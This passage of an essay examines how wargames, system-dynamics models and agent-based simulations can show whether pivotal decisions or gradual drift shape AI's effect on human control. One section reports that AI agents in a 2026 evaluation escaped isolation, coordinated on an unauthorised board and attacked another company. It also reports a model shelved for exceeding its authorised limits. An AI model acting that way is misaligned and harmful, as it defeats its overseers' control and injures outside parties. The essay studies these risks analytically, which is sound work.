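An experiment could test the Intelligence Rising facilitators' conclusion about incentives, at least within the game. Organisers could randomly assign 40 groups to two sets of rules. Under the first, a company that delays a dangerous model loses its lead. Under the second, an international agreement with inspections makes its rivals wait too. After each game, judges who don't know which rules applied would score the ending from 0 to 100 for how much control people still have over the future.

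In this invented case, the average score is 30 under the first set of rules and 60 under the second. Within each set, the scores have a standard deviation of 10, meaning that a typical game ends about 10 points from its own average. The overall average is 45, so each set's average is 15 points away from it. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean:

- The variance between the sets of rules is 15² = 225.
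- The variance within each set is 10² = 100.
- The total variance is 225 + 100 = 325.

The rules therefore account for 225/325, or about 69%, of the variance in the scores. Reporting that the future depends 69% on rules and 31% on decisions would be wrong for several reasons.

The remaining 31% of the variance includes the effects of the dice, the judges and the mix of people in each group, as well as the players' choices. Luck could explain all of it, or a single choice could. For example, suppose the president halts AI research in half of the games under the first set of rules, and those games all score 40 while the others all score 20. The average is still 30 and the standard deviation is still 10. The president's choice would then change the score by 20 points in every game, which most people would call pivotal, yet the rules would still account for 69% of the variance.

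The rules may also affect the outcome by changing players' choices. The second set may produce better endings only because it leads companies to delay. The rules and the delay would then be two steps in the same process, and it would make no sense to divide the credit between them.

The percentage also depends on which rules the organisers compare. If they had picked two milder versions with averages of 40 and 50, the rules would have accounted for only 20% of the variance (25/125). A choice that never varies contributes nothing to the variance. If no company delayed in any of the 40 games, delay's share would be zero, even if delaying would have added 50 points.

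To learn whether a particular choice shaped the outcome, the organisers have to vary that choice. They could tell half of the groups that the president has just ordered a halt and the other half that the president has decided against one, then let all the groups continue. This method comes closest to the definition of a pivotal decision, but it only tests the decision's effect in the game's world.

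Large effects are fairly easy to detect, but smaller ones require many games. With a standard deviation of 10, organisers would need about 63 games under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual significance level. The total of 126 is almost three times the number of games that the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years. Short online games make it possible to run that many, but they probably lose some of the face-to-face argument and emotional pressure that Perla and McGrady value. A designer could use long games to find out which choices people think are important, then test one or two of them in a shorter version.

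### OpenAI's pause and its agents' message board

Two connected events in 2026 show how hard these questions are to answer outside a game. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

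The pause would fit easily into a wargame, because an identifiable company decided on it at a particular time in response to something like an inject. The agents' behaviour is harder to classify. No person at OpenAI seems to have chosen it, and it built up through many small exchanges, so it looks like distributed drift. But it took days rather than years, and agents from one developer probably have much more in common than thousands of separate firms do. People had also decided how to run the evaluation and isolate the agents. In the AI 2027 exercise, the same events would probably appear as a decision by the person playing the AI.

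It's unclear whether the pause changed the outcome, since nobody can replay August 2026 without it. OpenAI has since held back again, dropping plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). At least one real company has therefore done something that no team did in 43 games, which is a good reason not to treat the games as a forecast. However, OpenAI already had another flagship model on the market and could expect to release more, whereas a team that waits on the last turn of Intelligence Rising may be giving up its only chance to win.

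## Putting a system-dynamics model behind the players

If the players' choices feed into a system-dynamics model, which tracks quantities that build up or drain away over time, the organisers can change one choice, run the model again and compare the outcomes. This avoids a problem with having facilitators replay the game, which is that they will remember how it went the first time. The model can also show changes that no player ordered, such as offices gradually handing over their work.

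### Stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. Suppose a country has a stock of 100,000 clerks who can sort insurance claims without AI. Training is the flow in, and retirement is the flow out. If 8,000 clerks retire and 3,000 finish training each year, the stock shrinks by 5,000 a year. If the government more than doubles training to 7,000 a year, the stock still shrinks by 1,000 a year.

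Delays make such a stock harder to manage. If training takes two years, a minister who pays for extra places will see no new clerks for two years and may decide that the policy has failed.

A feedback loop exists when a stock affects its own flows. With fewer clerks, offices rely more on AI, so recruits get less practice and fewer of them become competent clerks. This is a reinforcing loop, because the loss of clerks leads to further losses. A balancing loop works against a change. For example, if AI makes mistakes that annoy customers, offices may rehire clerks until the complaints stop.

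At the start of each turn, the facilitator would read out the current stocks, and the players would make their choices. Someone would then translate the choices into changes in the flows, and the computer would calculate the next two years. The success of a president's order to return office work to people would depend on the stock of trained clerks, rather than on a dice roll as it might in Intelligence Rising.

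The translation step still requires judgement. A licensing law might slow AI adoption by a tenth or by half, and the facilitator has to pick a number. The model only works out what follows from that number. Two well-established games avoid the problem by having players choose numbers directly.

### The Beer Distribution Game

MIT developed the Beer Distribution Game to introduce management students to economic dynamics, and it has almost no story. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill incoming orders, and their only decision is how much beer to order from the next company up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Pennies represent cases of beer. Orders and deliveries both take time, so players wait at least three weeks for what they order.

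Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes a customer costs $1.00. Everyone puts a dollar in a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost takes it. Players can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in every inventory and orders of four cases a week all along the chain. The only outside change comes in week 5, when customer demand rises to eight cases a week, where it stays until the end.

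John Sterman of MIT analysed the results in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), which he published as a journal article in 1989. He collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. Their 44 players included undergraduates, doctoral students and senior executives. Orders and inventories swung widely in all 11 games. The retailer ran short and ordered more, which emptied the wholesaler's inventory, and the shortage moved up the chain. Between weeks 20 and 25, players typically owed their customers about 35 cases. Then the beer they had ordered during the shortage arrived, and by about week 30 they had a surplus of around 40 cases. Consumers' orders had risen by four cases a week, but the factory's rose by 28 at their peak, seven times as much.

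The average team had costs of $2,028. Sterman also had a computer run all four companies with a simple ordering rule that used only the information players had. With the best settings he could find, the total was $204.

He attributes the swings to players neglecting beer that was already on its way. He compares them to a hungry diner who orders another dinner whenever the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived. Judging by their orders, players took account of only about a third of the beer in the pipeline. Not knowing what the public would buy doesn't seem to be the main cause. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran a similar experiment in which every player knew the probabilities of different levels of demand, and the swings still appeared.

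After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed changes in customer demand for swings they had produced themselves. Many were shocked to learn that demand had risen once and stayed there, and some refused to believe it.

iSixSigma's *The Beer Distribution Game* gives the lesson as "structure produces behavior". This is only partly right, because the $204 result came from the same supply chain with the same delays. Better ordering would have avoided nine-tenths of the cost, so the structure didn't make the result inevitable. One player came close to showing this during a game. The person running the factory for a team called Suds took account of all the beer on order, and the factory's orders swung slightly less than the distributor's did.

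The structure explains why such different people produced such similar waves. It also suggests that changing any one week's order would probably have made little difference, though a change in the habit behind all 36 weeks of orders could have made a large one.

A game that consists entirely of decisions can therefore produce a result that nobody chose. Players learn why in the debrief, when the facilitator reveals the real demand. Sterman warns that experience alone may not teach them this, since people who blame outside events look for better forecasts instead of changing how they order. The debrief works because the facilitator can use a deck of cards to prove the players wrong. An AI exercise has no such deck, and the nearest substitute is to run its model again without the players' choices.

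### World Climate

World Climate adds a computer model to a more familiar kind of role-play. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, studied 39 sessions with 2,042 participants, each lasting between one and a half and three hours. The procedure was the same every time:

1. Participants join one of six delegations, which represent the United States, the European Union, China, India, the other developed countries and the other developing countries. The facilitator plays a senior UN official and explains the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.
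2. Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast. It also decides what to do about forests and how much money to give to, or ask from, a climate fund. The delegations negotiate and announce their pledges in short speeches.
3. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that takes about a second to calculate their effect on temperature, sea level and the acidity of the ocean until 2100.
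4. The pledges fall short, often leading to about 3.3°C of warming. Participants ask why, negotiate again and see the new result. After two or three rounds they discuss what happened.

The most common surprise is that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere can keep rising after emissions start to fall. Many delegations pledge to let emissions peak around 2030 or 2040 and then decline slightly, and they expect the atmospheric stock to decline too. But the stock grows as long as emissions exceed removals, just as a bath fills when the tap runs faster than the drain. When Rooney-Varga and colleagues wrote, emissions were about twice what oceans and plants removed, so a slight decline couldn't stop the rise.

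Participants filled in surveys before and after the sessions. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect size is the change divided by the typical spread of the answers:

| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing that human activity causes climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
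| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These effects are small by the usual conventions, and the evidence has clear weaknesses. Only 42% of participants provided usable surveys, and there was no comparison group that attended a lecture instead. Answering the first survey may have affected how people answered the second. The surveys also recorded people's intentions rather than their actions.

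The result on accumulation is the most relevant to drift. The score rose from 0.33 to 0.50, a useful gain from an afternoon's role-play, but about half of the answers were still wrong. People who came to feel more urgency or hope were more likely to want to act, but those whose knowledge increased were not.

World Climate is still decision-centred in its choice of roles, since one delegation speaks for nearly all of the developing world. But the model prevents players from reaching a good outcome through persuasion alone, because a speech can change another delegation's pledge but not how long carbon dioxide stays in the air.

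C-ROADS calculates only physical quantities, which gives it an advantage over a model of AI and society. It reproduces temperature records going back to 1850 and comes close to the projections of much larger climate models. It doesn't predict whether a parliament will ratify a pledge or whether voters will tolerate it. A model for an AI exercise would need equations for those political responses.

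### A model of delegation to AI

A very simple model shows what such equations could add. Let D be the share of a society's decisions that people have delegated to AI, and suppose that it starts at 5% and grows according to

dD/dt = rD(1 − D)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which D changes. Growth is slow at first because few offices have delegated anything that others could copy. It is fastest when D is 50% and slows again as fewer decisions remain to hand over. How fast D grows also depends on r, which is 0.5 a year here. All these values are invented.

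The odds, D/(1 − D), grow by the same factor every year. They start at 5/95, or 1 to 19, and reach 1 to 1 when D is 50%. This takes ln(19)/r = 2.94/0.5, or about 5.9 years.

Now suppose that the players intervene. They might pass an emergency measure that halves r for the first two years, or change something permanent that halves it for good, such as making firms liable for what their AI systems decide. They could also require people to take back a fifth of all delegated decisions each year, for example by letting every permission to delegate expire after a time. This adds a loss term, cD, with c = 0.2:

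dD/dt = rD(1 − D) − cD

| Change to the model | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Reaches 50% after | Eventually settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 74% | 96% | 5.9 years | 100% |
| r halved for two years | 19% | 64% | 93% | 6.9 years | 100% |
| r halved permanently | 13% | 28% | 51% | 11.8 years | 100% |
| Loss term added | 14% | 30% | 46% | 13.4 years | 60% |

The emergency measure delays the rise in D by one year. In a role-play, it might have been the climax, with a president overruling the cabinet to pass it. A more drastic order does little better. If a government forces offices to take back half of their delegated decisions when D reaches 50%, D falls to 25% but returns to 50% about 2.2 years later.

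The loss term moves the point where growth stops to D = 1 − c/r = 60%, where as many decisions return to people each year as people hand over. Each year, 12% of all decisions still move in each direction. Observers would see no turning point, and the society would look busy rather than settled.

Halving r permanently and adding the loss term still give similar results after eight years (28% and 30%), but very different ones after thirty (99% and 60%). A game of Intelligence Rising would end long before year thirty, so its players would conclude that the two policies were about equally good.

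The table compares temporary changes with permanent ones. Either kind can start with a decision, so the table doesn't show that decisions are unimportant. A parliament could add the loss term with a single vote to pass the expiry rule, and that vote would be pivotal by the definition used so far if the rule stayed in force. The model assumes that it would, although firms would have a reason to lobby against it every year. The model also assumes that the two-year measure has no lasting effect, which guarantees that the measure will look unimportant.

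### Where the equations could come from

One way to build a model for an existing exercise is to watch people play and infer the equations from what happens. *Blind Modeling the Peace Game* (Clancy, Gawrys and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a two-day exercise for US officials. About 30 participants play the American embassy team in Ikhaya, a fictional African country in crisis. Retired senior officers play Washington and the local government, and decide by consensus what the team's actions achieve.

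Four observers attended: a system scientist, a geographer who took ethnographic notes, and two interns. None had seen the game before or been trained in it. The system scientist charted nine things over time, including teamwork, energy, stress, and whether players saw their situation as simple, complicated or complex. The researchers drew a causal loop diagram from these charts, with arrows showing how each quantity raises or lowers others.

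According to the diagram, players first learned how many parts the situation had, then used their experience of embassy work to understand how those parts affected each other. Tiredness interfered with both, and late on the first day players went back to a simpler view of the situation than they had held a few hours earlier.

Clancy and colleagues call their diagram a hypothesis. It comes from one session, and they don't report testing it on another. It also mostly describes the people in the room. Ikhaya's economy and politics existed only in the scenario and the officers' judgement, so observing the session could not show how a real country works. The same would be true of an AI exercise. Observers might work out that a facilitator always makes regulation fail after the third turn, which would be worth knowing, but it would only show what the facilitator believes about regulation.

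Slow change is usually most visible at the end of a game. If tiredness leaves players least able to think about a complex system at that point, they may prefer a simple story about who did what. A break before the debrief would be an easy precaution.

### Models of AI from 2025 and 2026

Quite a few published models can now supply equations too. The closest to the example above is in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). It also has a delegated share that grows in proportion to D(1 − D), but the pace isn't fixed. People delegate faster the more AI's ability exceeds their own, and faster still if others are delegating. A second stock, human skill, grows with practice and decays when people delegate.

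These two stocks form a reinforcing loop. For any AI less capable than the best humans, the model has two stable outcomes, separated by a tipping point. People either keep all their skills and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skills left. If skill falls below the tipping point, switching off the AI hardly helps, because people need some skill to relearn the rest.

This makes the timing of a slowdown matter more than it does in the simple model, where a two-year slowdown delays the 50% mark by one year whether it starts immediately or three years later. In Park and colleagues' model, a temporary slowdown could prevent the collapse if it came just before the tipping point but would achieve almost nothing afterwards, so a president's emergency order might be pivotal. Whether a system-dynamics model gives more weight to drift or to decisions therefore depends on its equations.

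Other recent models describe different parts of the problem:

- *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) connects people's thinking skills, the quality of the data they produce and the ability of AI systems that learn from the data. People who leave more of their thinking to AI produce worse data, which eventually harms the AI too.
- *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person and an AI adviser. Someone who asks for driving directions stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. The adviser's influence helps it to gain more influence, although the person's goals never change.
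- *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a 2026 project, traces loops between AI capabilities, harm to the public and regulation.
- RAND has a model of competing blocs in which better AI leads to wider use, which pays for better AI. A bloc that falls far enough behind can't catch up.

RAND's model would suit a conventional wargame about a race between great powers. Its feedback loops make an early lead more valuable, so players would have good reason to treat the first few turns as decisive.

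*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews the economics literature on AI races, including a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but can't if it is high. Such models are used to work out what calculating competitors would do, so they aren't system-dynamics models, but they could supply some of the assumptions for one.

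Nobody seems to have published an account of a role-play that combines human players with a system-dynamics model of AI. Two projects come fairly close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players race under formal rules, but the race is short and has only a few moves. In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, language models play four AI companies and a jury updates the world every simulated year, so it has no human players and no fixed set of equations.

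The gap is slightly surprising, since the combination has proved practical for years in World Climate. Over 42,000 people played it between August 2015 and May 2018, and Climate Interactive's *World Climate Simulation* offers versions for up to 500 people at once. The likely obstacle is that nobody has an equivalent of C-ROADS for society.

### Beliefs in the equations

A facilitator who thinks governments are powerless has to say so in front of the players, who can object. The same belief is harder to notice when it is a term in an equation, which also makes the result look more scientific.

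The expiry rule is a good example. The loss term cD assumes that people can always take back a fifth of delegated decisions, even when they have delegated nearly all of them. Suppose instead that taking work back requires people who still do that kind of work, so that the loss is cD(1 − D). The model then becomes

dD/dt = (r − c)D(1 − D)

This is the original equation with a slower pace of 0.3. Delegation reaches 50% after about 9.8 years and goes on to 100%. The same law, with the same c, now only delays the outcome it prevented before. Both versions are reasonable, and players who saw only one would come away sure of an outcome that depended on which version the designer chose.

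Leaving something out has similar effects. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* describes a constant struggle to limit the model's scope, because every part could have become a model of its own. The model includes a factor only if it has research behind it and contributes to a feedback loop that matters for governance. The rule is sensible, but it excludes anything nobody has studied yet. The model may therefore have no place for a player's new idea, and Schelling saw such ideas as the main benefit of games.

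### Measuring what goes into them

Even if the equations were right, the numbers would be very uncertain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year after they delegate decisions to AI, and calls this conservative. A study it relies on found that people's ability to correct an AI's decisions fell by 10% to 15% a month. An institution losing 8% a year would still have 43% of its capacity after ten years, while one losing 10% a month would have 28% after one year. In a game with two-year turns, the first institution could wait several turns before acting, but the second would lose nearly all its capacity by the end of the first turn.

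Park and colleagues fit their model to data on students, doctors, drivers and pilots. For each group, they estimate how fast skill decays using a single measured decline, and they acknowledge that one measurement can't test the model. For pilots, they treat the 38% who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. They also fit the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022.

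Their main result is that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, a threshold they found in a version of the model that simulates many individuals. They put GPT-4 at 86% in March 2023 by averaging four tests of knowledge and programming, so a game that used these figures would start with the collapse already under way. They also calculate that reserving 20% of tasks for people would preserve 92% more skill than their baseline. Players would presumably treat this as the answer, although it depends on the same uncertain numbers.

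It is unclear which quantity to measure. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes what people can do without AI, how dependent on it they have become and how much work they hand over to it. In one of its examples, two groups are both 68% accurate on their own, but one would catch more of the AI's mistakes. A model with a single stock called "skill" would represent the two groups as identical.

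People may also still be in control when D is high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A society could delegate 96% of its decisions and remain in charge if it could reverse them. A game would need a separate stock for this ability, which is the hardest to measure because the only sure test is to attempt a reversal. Kulveit and colleagues call for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops but leave open where the tipping points are.

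### Looking for the winning move

Players given a model may treat it as a puzzle. In the simple delegation model, anyone who sees the equation can work out that D falls to zero if c is at least as large as r. The group would set c to 0.5, and the debrief would be about how a single law saved humanity. The exercise would then be back to decision-centred framing, with a graph to support it.

Hiding the model's equations from players helps only the first time they play. According to iSixSigma, people who have played the Beer Distribution Game before must promise not to reveal its trick. C-ROADS instead lets users change its assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and see how much the result depends on them.

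An AI exercise could do something similar by having two groups play with different equations, one with the loss term cD and the other with cD(1 − D). Both groups might pass the expiry rule at the start. After eight years their shares would be 30% and 37%, close enough for both groups to feel that the rule was working. The facilitator could then stop the game, show them both equations and ask what they would have to measure to find out which one their game was using.

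## Agent-based models and simulated societies

An agent-based model gives each firm its own circumstances and its own rule, and simulates what happens when they all follow their rules at once. A system-dynamics model instead uses equations that treat a million firms as a single quantity.

To simulate insurers handing claims over to AI, for example, a designer might create 1,000 insurers (the agents) with different costs and numbers of clerks. The designer decides which competitors each insurer can see and gives it a rule, such as automating next year if a third of those competitors have already done so. The computer then steps through the years, applying each insurer's rule and updating its situation. Some events are random, such as whose software makes an embarrassing mistake, so the designer runs the model hundreds of times and looks at the range of outcomes.

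None of the rules mentions the industry as a whole, so if nearly every insurer has automated after fifteen years, nobody in the model chose that result. The designer can also rerun a simulation with the same random events and change only one insurer's rule, which gives a much cleaner comparison than people replaying a game can provide.

### A hundred firms and a missing second adopter

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square who each join a riot once enough others have. He suggests applying the same reasoning to strikes, voting and the spread of innovations, so it should also work for firms adopting AI.

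Suppose that each of 100 firms has a threshold, the number of other firms that must adopt AI before it does. One firm has a threshold of 0, one has 1, one has 2, and so on up to 99. The firm with threshold 0 adopts AI first, which leads the firm with threshold 1 to adopt, then the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have adopted.

If one firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first firm still adopts, but no other firm is willing to be second, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51.

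In general, if r(t) is the share of firms that have adopted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Adoption stops when F(r) = r. In the altered example this happens at 1%, because only 1% of firms have a threshold of 1% or less.

No leader chose either result. Someone who saw only the endings would probably call the first group enthusiasts and the second sceptics, although the two groups are almost identical. Granovetter warns against this inference, which is also easy to make in a debrief.

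But the second firm's choice was pivotal, and the pioneer's wasn't, since the pioneer adopts in both versions. The second firm didn't stand out by size or fame, so a designer who gives seats to the most powerful actors would leave it out. If a government somehow knew that this was the problem, it could get the other 98 firms to adopt by subsidising one of the two firms with threshold 2.

The example therefore contains both distributed drift and a pivotal decision. Other firms also matter, to different degrees. Adoption stops at 50 if the firm with threshold 50 becomes slightly more cautious, but at 98 if the firm with threshold 98 does.

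### What happens when firms act out of turn

All this assumes that a firm never moves before its threshold or hesitates after it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relax the assumption. In their version, an agent with threshold T acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where L is the percentage that has already acted and m sets how strictly agents keep to their thresholds. Agents can also drop out again. With m = 0.2, agents depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, and most of these errors happen when L is close to T.

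In the stalled example, each of the two firms with threshold 2 now has a 45% chance of adopting at the next step, so the stall is unlikely to last. Macy and Evtushenko found that random behaviour usually made the outcome easier to predict. They drew groups of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Under strict thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, every group reached full participation, mostly within 25 steps.

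The pivotal role of an obscure firm may therefore be partly an artefact of modelling firms as unrealistically consistent. In a real economy, some manager will buy the software early because of a persuasive salesman, and this will keep the cascade going without the missing second adopter. In these simulations, randomness rescued cascades that would otherwise have stalled but never stopped one that would have succeeded, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few cautious firms could hold back delegation to AI.

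Group size strongly affects this result. With 1,000 agents, the randomness removed the uncertainty within ten steps. Outcomes among ten agents still varied widely after 100 steps, because one unusual member makes a large difference in a small group and there are fewer chances for someone to act out of turn. Most wargames have about ten players. This suggests that individuals could look pivotal in a wargame simply because the group is small, even if similar people would hardly matter in a group of a thousand.

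### A race that unsafe developers win

A threshold says nothing about why a firm wants to follow the others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, supply a reason, which is that cutting corners on safety can win a race. Their model has a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs towards supremacy in some area of AI. (They calculate how often each strategy appears in the long run instead of simulating thousands of histories, but the ingredients are the same as in an agent-based model.)

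A race takes W rounds of safe development. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs c, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is s times as fast. The two developers share the round's profits, b, in proportion to their speed. If b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and nobody checks for unsafe work, one round pays:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
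| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe work earns more in a given round, whatever the rival does. The developer that finishes first also wins a large prize, B, which the two share if they finish together. But a developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that works unsafely half the time faces half that risk. There may also be a chance that a monitor catches unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing that round.

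Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying the rival's last move. Sometimes a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the profits along the way, and a little algebra shows when unsafe work spreads. Two safe developers get half of the prize each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off if all are safe when

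1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safety spreads depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of rival. A safe developer gets half of the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so its total is 1/2. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, a total of 3/2, which speed and risk multiply by s(1 − p). Safety has the advantage when

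1/2 > (3/2)s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. If the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without help. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe work still takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation is essential there. The zone grows when more than two teams race, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

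Below 33%, unsafe development is better even for the group, and the model implies that regulators should leave it alone. That advice needs care because the "group" consists only of developers. The main model has no customers or bystanders for a disaster to harm, and an extension spreads the damage only among the participants in the race.

In long races, the prize is too distant to matter much and safe strategies usually do well. How often monitors catch unsafe work then becomes important. In some of these cases Han and colleagues recommend encouraging more risk, so misjudging how far away the finish is can reverse the model's advice.

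The model represents drift in an industry's standards quite well, since each developer only copies what seems to work. Unlike a role-play, it reduces the regulator to a probability of detection, which has no doubts and faces no elections. The model can therefore show the effects of stricter monitoring, but not whether any government would introduce it.

However, the model assumes, as Intelligence Rising does, that everyone is in a race, and replacing eight players with a hundred simulated ones does not correct that assumption. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, points out that existing models largely assume that the winner takes everything. Several AI systems might instead coexist, and laboratories might share safety tests.

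### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a rare check on such a model, in which 338 people recruited online played a two-player version with the payoffs in the table above. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received 100 points but could lose everything to a setback. The maximum probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player reached it only by choosing unsafe work every time.

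A version of the theory with four strategies predicts unsafe choices 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at these three levels, so nearly all choices should switch from unsafe to safe between 60% and 90%. The researchers found no significant difference between those two groups. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The other player did seem to matter. People were more likely to act unsafely after their rival had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. Still, the patterns would fit the slow governments and hurried companies of a wargame quite well, and they suggest that a developer's first unsafe step could provoke others to act unsafely too.

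The theory can fit the data better if its agents copy success much less reliably and experiment more often. The sudden change between 60% and 90% then largely disappears. As with the missing second adopter, that change depended on agents who follow their rules more strictly than people do. But the researchers chose these settings because they fitted the data, so the better fit is only weak support for the theory.

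### Simulating a gradual loss of influence

Simulations of people gradually losing influence to AI are still at an early stage. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses an agent-based model in which individuals repeatedly hand tasks to an AI that is sometimes unavailable. It explores whether delegation makes people more productive in the short run while weakening what they can do alone, and whether they can still cope with unfamiliar problems. One reason to simulate people is that an experiment might damage real people's skills. The paper describes the model as a stylised testbed and doesn't claim that it realistically represents human thinking.

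Park and colleagues' model of human skill also has a version with many individuals. Both models cover only one part of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and nobody seems to have published an agent-based model of the whole process.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests a starting point for a simulation. It argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, competition could spread that work.

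A designer could turn this into rules fairly easily. Each of 1,000 firms would have either a human team or a mixed one, and mixed teams would cost less but serve customers' deeper interests slightly less well. Firms would copy profitable competitors, as in the AI race. Customers would leave a firm if they noticed the decline, and voters would support regulation if enough of them had been affected. The designer could then look for the conditions under which customers and voters react in time.

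Such a model would also need to vary how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two of the gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Schools and regulators might catch up if AI stopped improving for ten years after half the firms had switched, but a simulation in which progress never pauses can't show this.

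### Companion modelling in Senegal

The people whose behaviour a model describes usually can't read its code, so they can't object to it. Companion modelling addresses this by turning the model into a role-play.

Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty (2001) describe an early case in *Role-Playing Games for Opening the Black Box of Multi-Agent Systems*. They had built an agent-based model of irrigation schemes in the Senegal River valley, where farmers depend on shared water and credit. A scheme could fail through a combination of ordinary choices about when to plant, whether to repay a loan and how much water to take. The researchers simplified the model into a game and asked people from the valley to play it. The players made the choices that simulated farmers made in the model, saw how the whole scheme fared, and discussed how the game differed from their own experience.

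The discussion matters more here than in a normal wargame, because the players are judging the model as well as each other. A farmer can object that nobody would refuse water to a relative, and the modeller can then change the rule and run the simulation again. The game also makes the simulation easier to follow, since players have already done by hand what the computer does faster.

An AI version could include claims managers, clerks and customers instead of people who normally advise presidents. Each manager would decide every turn how much checking to keep. A manager might object that insurers don't copy their competitors but do whatever their auditors accept. That would be a valuable discovery, because it would mean that a few auditing firms make the important choice, rather than a thousand insurers, and one of those firms might be pivotal.

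The method works best when players know the situation well. Farmers in an irrigation scheme have years of experience with water and debt, but no claims manager has worked in an industry where AI makes nearly all the decisions, so claims managers' objections would be most useful for the early turns. Players' agreement is weaker evidence than their criticism, because players who find the game realistic have only seen behaviour that its rules allow.

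Scale is another difficulty. A dozen players can represent much of a small irrigation scheme, but not thousands of firms. The organisers could let the players set the rules for different types of firm and have a computer simulate the rest.

### Wargames played by language models

Language models can automate a role-play without reducing it to a few numerical rules. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduces Snow Globe, a free program from IQT Labs that uses them this way.

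Snow Globe has three kinds of agent. A player is a language model with a written persona, such as a lawyer or a head of state. A team collects its members' answers and has a designated leader combine them into one. The control acts as facilitator and can write the scenario, suggest who should have a role, produce injects, judge the results and answer questions about the game afterwards. People can take over any of these jobs, and different players can have different information.

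In each turn, the control sends every player the history so far and asks what it would do. It then adjudicates by passing the plans to a language model with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". The designers found that the story also needed events no leader had ordered, such as riots, so they added "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction.

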